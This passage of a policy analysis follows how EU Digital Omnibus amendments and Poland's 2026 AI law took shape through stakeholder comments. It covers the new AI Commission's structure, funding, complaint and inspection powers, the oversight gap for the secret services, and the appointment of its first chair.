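Claims about cost are harder to judge. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 (around 4%) to the price of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add up to €7,500 more. These sums are modest for a bank but not for a start-up with one product. It's also uncertain whether loosening the rules saves money. In *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the Jacques Delors Centre criticises the projected savings as based on a one-sided calculation, and doubts that European companies would benefit most in a market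 dominated by foreign firms.

### The Digital Omnibus, comment by comment

The Commission proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk rules start once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready. If it never confirmed this, the rules would start anyway in December 2027 and August 2028, the dates that now apply.

Panoptykon signed two comments in gov.pl's table. In one, it objected that the Commission could bring the dates forward if it decided that "the market is ready", which created uncertainty for supervisory authorities, companies and users. Meta, the American Chamber of Commerce in Poland (AmCham) and the Polish Chamber of Commerce (KIG) made nearly the same complaint but wanted very different remedies.

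| Commenter | Request | Outcome in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panoptykon | No movable start dates | Met |
| Związek Cyfrowa Polska, a digital industry association | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Met exactly |
| Meta | One date for all high-risk systems, six months after the standards are ready and not before August 2027 | Fixed dates, but two of them |
| AI Chamber | A two-year pause for all rules not yet in application | Only the high-risk rules moved, by 12 or 16 months |
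| Meta, AmCham, KIG | Later enforcement for general-purpose models | Not met |
| Meta, KIG | Until February 2027 for all generative systems to mark their output | Not met; only older systems got extra time, until December 2026 |
| Meta, AmCham, KIG | More central supervision by the AI Office | Met at least in part |

Panoptykon therefore got the certainty it had asked for, but with the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Industry got the delay, though not the general pause that several groups wanted.

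Panoptykon's second comment concerned Article 77, which lets bodies that protect fundamental rights demand documents about high-risk systems. The Commission wanted these bodies, such as the labour inspectorate or the children's ombudsman, to go through the market surveillance authority. Panoptykon warned that this would slow them down.

The table also contains an objection to the deletion of Article 49(2), which makes providers register systems they have exempted under Article 6(3). The author column in that row is blank, so the objection can't count as Panoptykon's position. AmCham and the employers' confederation Lewiatan welcomed the deletion.

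The table contains fewer independent opinions than comments. KIG's opening comment is close to a Polish translation of Meta's, and AmCham repeats whole paragraphs of Meta's in English. The table doesn't show who wrote the shared text first, or whether the three coordinated. Vranken has described a similar pattern in Brussels, where seemingly independent groups create an impression of consensus.

But businesses were divided too. The IT chamber PIIT wanted to move duties from companies that use general-purpose models to the companies that build them, while Meta argued for managing risk where someone uses the system. Meta and AmCham also opposed lighter penalties for medium-sized companies, which would have helped some of their smaller competitors.

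The Polish government had already taken a side before it collected these comments: in 2025 it proposed pausing the Act. In a May interview with Rzeczpospolita, *Wiceminister cyfryzacji* (2026), deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski said that Poland was pleased with the deal and that it was more about delay than simplification. He argued that the state can't demand full compliance from companies until the Commission issues guidelines.

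On 15 April 2026, shortly before the trilogue, Panoptykon joined about 40 organisations in an open letter published by EDRi. They asked the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus because it weakened protection and because the Commission had neither assessed its impact nor consulted the public properly. The demand failed, and the organisations had little hope of a better result on Article 77, since by their account all three institutions' positions weakened the rights bodies.

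The signatories had more success with Article 49(2). Parliament and the Council had both restored the duty to register in their negotiating positions, against the wishes of Lewiatan and AmCham. But the signatories objected that neither version required the database to include the provider's reason for exempting its system. Panoptykon could find a self-exempted recruitment tool there but would have to ask the provider or the authority why it was not considered high-risk.

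## Poland's AI law and its supervisory authority

Poland's supervisory authority for the AI Act is the AI Commission, which did not exist until the autumn of 2026. *Unfinished Architecture?*, a legal analysis of the Polish bill, notes that member states had to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025. Poland's law came into force on 11 August 2026, but its provisions on complaints, inspections and fines did not take effect until the end of October. The AI Act's first bans had applied since February 2025, so for almost 21 months no Polish authority could fine anyone under the Act for breaking them.

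### Two years of drafts

The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a pre-consultation in April 2024, asking four questions and receiving more than 50 replies. It published a first draft of the law in October 2024 and further versions in February, June and September 2025.

In the first draft of Poland's AI law, the prime minister chose the chair of the new supervisory authority from a shortlist drawn up by a selection committee. The Polish Chamber of Commerce (KIG), in its *opinia do ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), wanted the law to guarantee that the committee's members knew enough about AI to judge the candidates. Under the final law, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, chooses the chair with the Senate's consent.

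The government approved the bill on 31 March 2026. The Sejm sent it to its digital affairs committee on 29 April, and the committee recommended it after two meetings in May, according to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026). The Sejm passed it on 11 June. President Karol Nawrocki signed it in July, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026).

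### What business and public bodies wanted

Business groups complained that the bill promised to develop AI but mostly set up a supervisor. In February 2025, the IT chamber PIIT proposed renaming it the act on supervision of the AI market in its *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025). The American Chamber of Commerce (AmCham) objected to the authority's name, the Commission for the Development and Security of AI. Its *Stanowisko Amerykanskiej Izby Handlowej w Polsce dotyczace projektu ustawy* (2025) argued that other state bodies did most of the work on both development and security. The only security task AmCham found in the draft was collecting reports of serious incidents.

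The ministry kept both names but accepted other suggestions. PIIT's *Stanowisko nt Rezultatu konsultacji ustawy o systemach AI* (July 2025) welcomed the changes, but the chamber still thought the bill concentrated on supervision and enforcement.

The employers' confederation Konfederacja Lewiatan (2025) worried that Polish officials might claim power over companies with no physical presence in the country, since the draft did not limit the law to firms established in Poland. The ministry could hardly have added that limit, because the AI Act itself covers foreign providers that sell in the EU.

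Public bodies were more concerned with rights. Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, thanked the ministry for taking up comments on the first draft and sent a second opinion in March 2025. UODO, the data protection authority, was harsher and wrote that an early draft needed substantial changes to fit the AI Act. It reminded the ministry that EU law requires an independent body to supervise data protection, and that in Poland only UODO fills that role.

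The ministry was reluctant to accept comments that asked for more than the AI Act required. One proposal would have required employers to assess, together with trade unions, how an AI system would affect pay, working conditions and equality before introducing it. The ministry replied that the bill was meant to implement existing obligations, and the final law contains no such duty.

### Who runs the AI Commission

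The final law, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), is item 1003 in that year's Journal of Laws (Dziennik Ustaw). Article 19 gives the AI Commission seven members: a chair, two deputies and four unpaid delegates from the regulators for competition and consumer protection, financial markets, broadcasting, and electronic communications. UODO has no seat. Business chambers had questioned the independence of delegates from ministries. Under the final law, ministries may send representatives to meetings but have no vote.

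The chair can serve two five-year terms. Parliament can dismiss the chair early only for the reasons in Article 30, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules. A minister therefore cannot directly remove the chair over a decision the minister dislikes.

However, the law slows the AI Commission's start. Article 21 requires at least five members to be present for a vote. Until the deputies take office, the Commission has only five members, the chair and four delegates, so one absent delegate can block every decision at a meeting. The selection panel for the deputies includes a representative of the advisory council, which the Commission must appoint first.

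This Social Council for AI will have 9 to 15 members, who serve for two years. Foundations that work on human rights or AI can nominate candidates, so Panoptykon probably could too. The council's opinions do not bind the AI Commission. But its most useful power for a watchdog may be that it can request proceedings against a company or public body under Article 58. The wording suggests that the AI Commission must then open them.

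### Dependence on the ministry

Article 43 is the weakest part of the design. The AI Commission has no office of its own, so a unit of the digital ministry does its administrative work. The Commission's inspectors are employees of that unit, so ministry employees would inspect any high-risk AI system the ministry used. A ministry employee may also represent the Commission in court.

The law has some safeguards. Staff are formally independent when they act on the AI Commission's behalf, and only the AI Commission can issue decisions on infringements. The ministry's director general must also cooperate with the chair on certain personnel matters. But an inspector whose career depends on the ministry may still hesitate to embarrass it.

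Money is a problem too. Article 126 caps what the law may cost the state budget:

| Year | Limit, in million zlotys |
| --- | --- |
| 2026 | 9.30 |
| 2027 | 23.74 |
| 2028 | 24.17 |
| 2029 | 24.89 |
| 2035 | 29.68 |

The spending limit rises by less than 2% between 2027 and 2028, but most of the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, so the work will probably grow much faster than the budget. If spending is at risk of exceeding the limit, the chair has to cut costs. The law does not set a minimum number of staff, although Panoptykon and its co-signatories warned in 2021 about understaffed supervisory authorities.

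### Complaints and company questions

Article 59 lets any person or organisation complain to the AI Commission, whether or not the system has affected them. Panoptykon can therefore complain in its own name, as the 2021 coalition had demanded. The coalition also wanted every complaint to trigger an investigation, but the AI Commission opens proceedings only if it finds that someone may have broken the law.

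Complainants have few rights after that. Under Article 60, the only parties to a case are those the proceedings are against, and the law gives the complainant no right of appeal. An organisation might be able to join a case under the general code of administrative procedure, which fills gaps in the AI law, but nobody has tested this yet.

The law treats companies better when they ask a question. For example, a firm that sells CV-sorting software and thinks its product is exempt from the high-risk rules can pay 150 zlotys to ask the AI Commission for an individual opinion. The opinion is due within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases. If the AI Commission misses the deadline, Article 12 treats the firm's own view as the official opinion, and the firm gets its money back. The AI Commission can correct the opinion later, but the firm must not suffer for having relied on it in the meantime.

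If a rejected applicant complains about the same software, the authority has no legal deadline for deciding whether to open a case, and proceedings may then last up to six months. An overworked authority would therefore have good reason to deal with companies' questions first.

Some of this may serve Szymielewicz's aims, since she had hoped for much more guidance from the regulator. The AI Commission can also publish general explanations of the rules. It must publish its individual opinions after removing confidential information, so Panoptykon will be able to read them and object to the lenient ones.

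### Inspections and fines

Inspectors can demand documents, emails and access to IT systems, but they must normally give at least seven days' notice and work remotely. Article 49 allows surprise or on-site inspections only if there is a well-founded suspicion, or a significant likelihood, of harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. If inspectors find a problem, the AI Commission first issues recommendations, usually with at least 30 days to comply.

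Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request inspections and proceedings. This matters to Panoptykon, which had opposed requiring these bodies to go through the market surveillance authority to get documents. The chair decides which bodies are on the list.

Fines follow the ceilings in the AI Act, and the Polish law contains no exemption or lower ceiling for public bodies. A company that stops the infringement and discloses everything can reach a settlement that cuts the fine by 20% to 70%, or by 30% to 90% if it reported itself. In exceptional cases the AI Commission may waive the penalty. A company cannot settle if the infringement led to certain serious incidents.

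### Police and secret services

The law covers the police and border guards, but not defence, military intelligence or national security matters that involve the special services.

Article 2(2) of the Polish law goes further than the AI Act's national security exemption, because it depends on who uses a system rather than what the system is for. It makes the prime minister, or a minister who coordinates the special services, responsible for checking how those services use AI. As worded, the article seems to apply even when a system also has other purposes and the AI Act covers it. The service would then have to follow European rules, but the government would decide whether it had complied.

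This is almost the opposite of the independent oversight body that Szymielewicz had asked for. The law makes one small improvement to transparency by requiring the Internal Security Agency and the Foreign Intelligence Agency to add a separate part on AI to their activity reports, but they do not have to publish that part.

It is not entirely clear who should supervise AI systems used by the police. Article 5 of the Polish law makes the AI Commission the market surveillance authority, with no exception for the police. But Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires biometric and other high-risk systems in policing, migration and border control to be supervised by the data protection authority or a body that meets the same standards of independence. Those standards include having its own staff and a separate budget, both of which the AI Commission lacks.

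An earlier version of the bill contained a clause on cooperation between the AI Commission and the data protection authority (UODO) in these cases. After a meeting of government lawyers on 2 March 2026, UODO welcomed the clause's removal, probably because it thought the AI Act already gave the task to UODO. The final law does not settle which authority is responsible. If Panoptykon wants to complain about face recognition by the police, it may have to write to both.

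### Demands and results

The table compares demands from this and earlier debates with the final law. The positions of Panoptykon and Szymielewicz come from the 2021 statement and her 2024 interview, not from comments in the government's consultations.

| Demand | Who made it | Final provision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let public-interest organisations complain | 2021 coalition, including Panoptykon | Article 59: any person or organisation may complain | Met |
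| Investigate every complaint | 2021 coalition, including Panoptykon | Article 58: proceedings only if an infringement seems possible | Not met |
| Provide enough supervisory staff | 2021 coalition, including Panoptykon | Articles 43 and 126: a ministry unit and a spending limit | Not guaranteed |
| Create an independent body to oversee the secret services | Szymielewicz | Article 2(2): the prime minister or a coordinating minister | Not met |
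| Give much more guidance | Szymielewicz | Articles 8–17: individual opinions and general explanations | Met on paper |
| Respect the special position of the data protection authority | UODO | Articles 19, 20 and 92: no seat, but cooperation and a say on data protection in test projects | Partly met |
| Open the post of chair to more candidates, including humanities graduates | KIG | Article 28: any master's degree, but a record in AI and management experience in IT | Mostly not met |
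| Limit the law to firms established in Poland | Konfederacja Lewiatan | Article 3: same companies as in the AI Act | Not met |
| Rename the law to reflect market supervision | PIIT | Title unchanged | Not met |

Industry did better than its three rows show, because Chapter 7 sets up a regulatory sandbox where companies can test AI systems under supervision with some of the usual requirements suspended. Small and medium-sized companies take part for free.

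### The first chair

Parliament had two months from 11 August to appoint the chair. Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* that on 4 September the Sejm gave its speaker, or any group of 35 deputies, the right to nominate candidates.

In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other organisations asked the speakers of both houses of parliament to publish the list of candidates for chair of KRiBSI and hold a public hearing. They argued that an open process would make an independent and qualified chair more likely. The announcement doesn't list the signatories, but the letter's file name begins with "Panoptykon", which suggests that the foundation wrote or sent it.

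Both requests were met within a week, at least formally. On 11 September, Łozińska (2026) announced in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that a hearing would take place the following Tuesday, and named the only candidate so far, Pamela Krzypkowska, who was deputy director of the digital ministry's GovTech department. It is unclear whether the appeal led to the hearing or the Senate had already planned it.

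Krzypkowska knew the law well. In February 2025, when she was director of the ministry's research and innovation department, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji (2025) listed her in the impact assessment as the contact for the bill's content. At the Senate hearing on 15 September, civil society representatives asked her about the regulator's independence, support for businesses and the safety of users, including in elections. She said that regulatory sandboxes would be a priority. The first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026).

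Her career does not show that she will be lenient with the ministry, which cannot dismiss her. She now relies on the ministry, her former employer, for staff, but an outsider would have had the same problem.

The Sejm appointed her on 18 September. She wanted to start with the labelling of deepfakes, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026).

These priorities fit the AI Act's timetable, since the rules on all three subjects now apply. The AI Commission can't yet enforce the high-risk rules on the uses that worry Panoptykon most, such as police tools and border surveillance.

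### Complaints before the complaints procedure

The first complaints were already coming in by the end of September, according to *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), Rzeczpospolita's interview with Krzypkowska. The complaints procedure took effect about four weeks later. Krzypkowska also argued that people are behind AI "black boxes", so nobody should shift responsibility for them onto the technology.

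The AI Commission (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji) has since held its first meeting, launched its online services and opened recruitment for the advisory council. Its website has pages for complaints and individual opinions.

The chair must report to the Sejm by 31 March each year, with the first report due in 2027. Article 26 requires the report to include inspection results and the number of opinions and decisions. It does not expressly require the number of complaints, so Panoptykon may have to ask for that figure.
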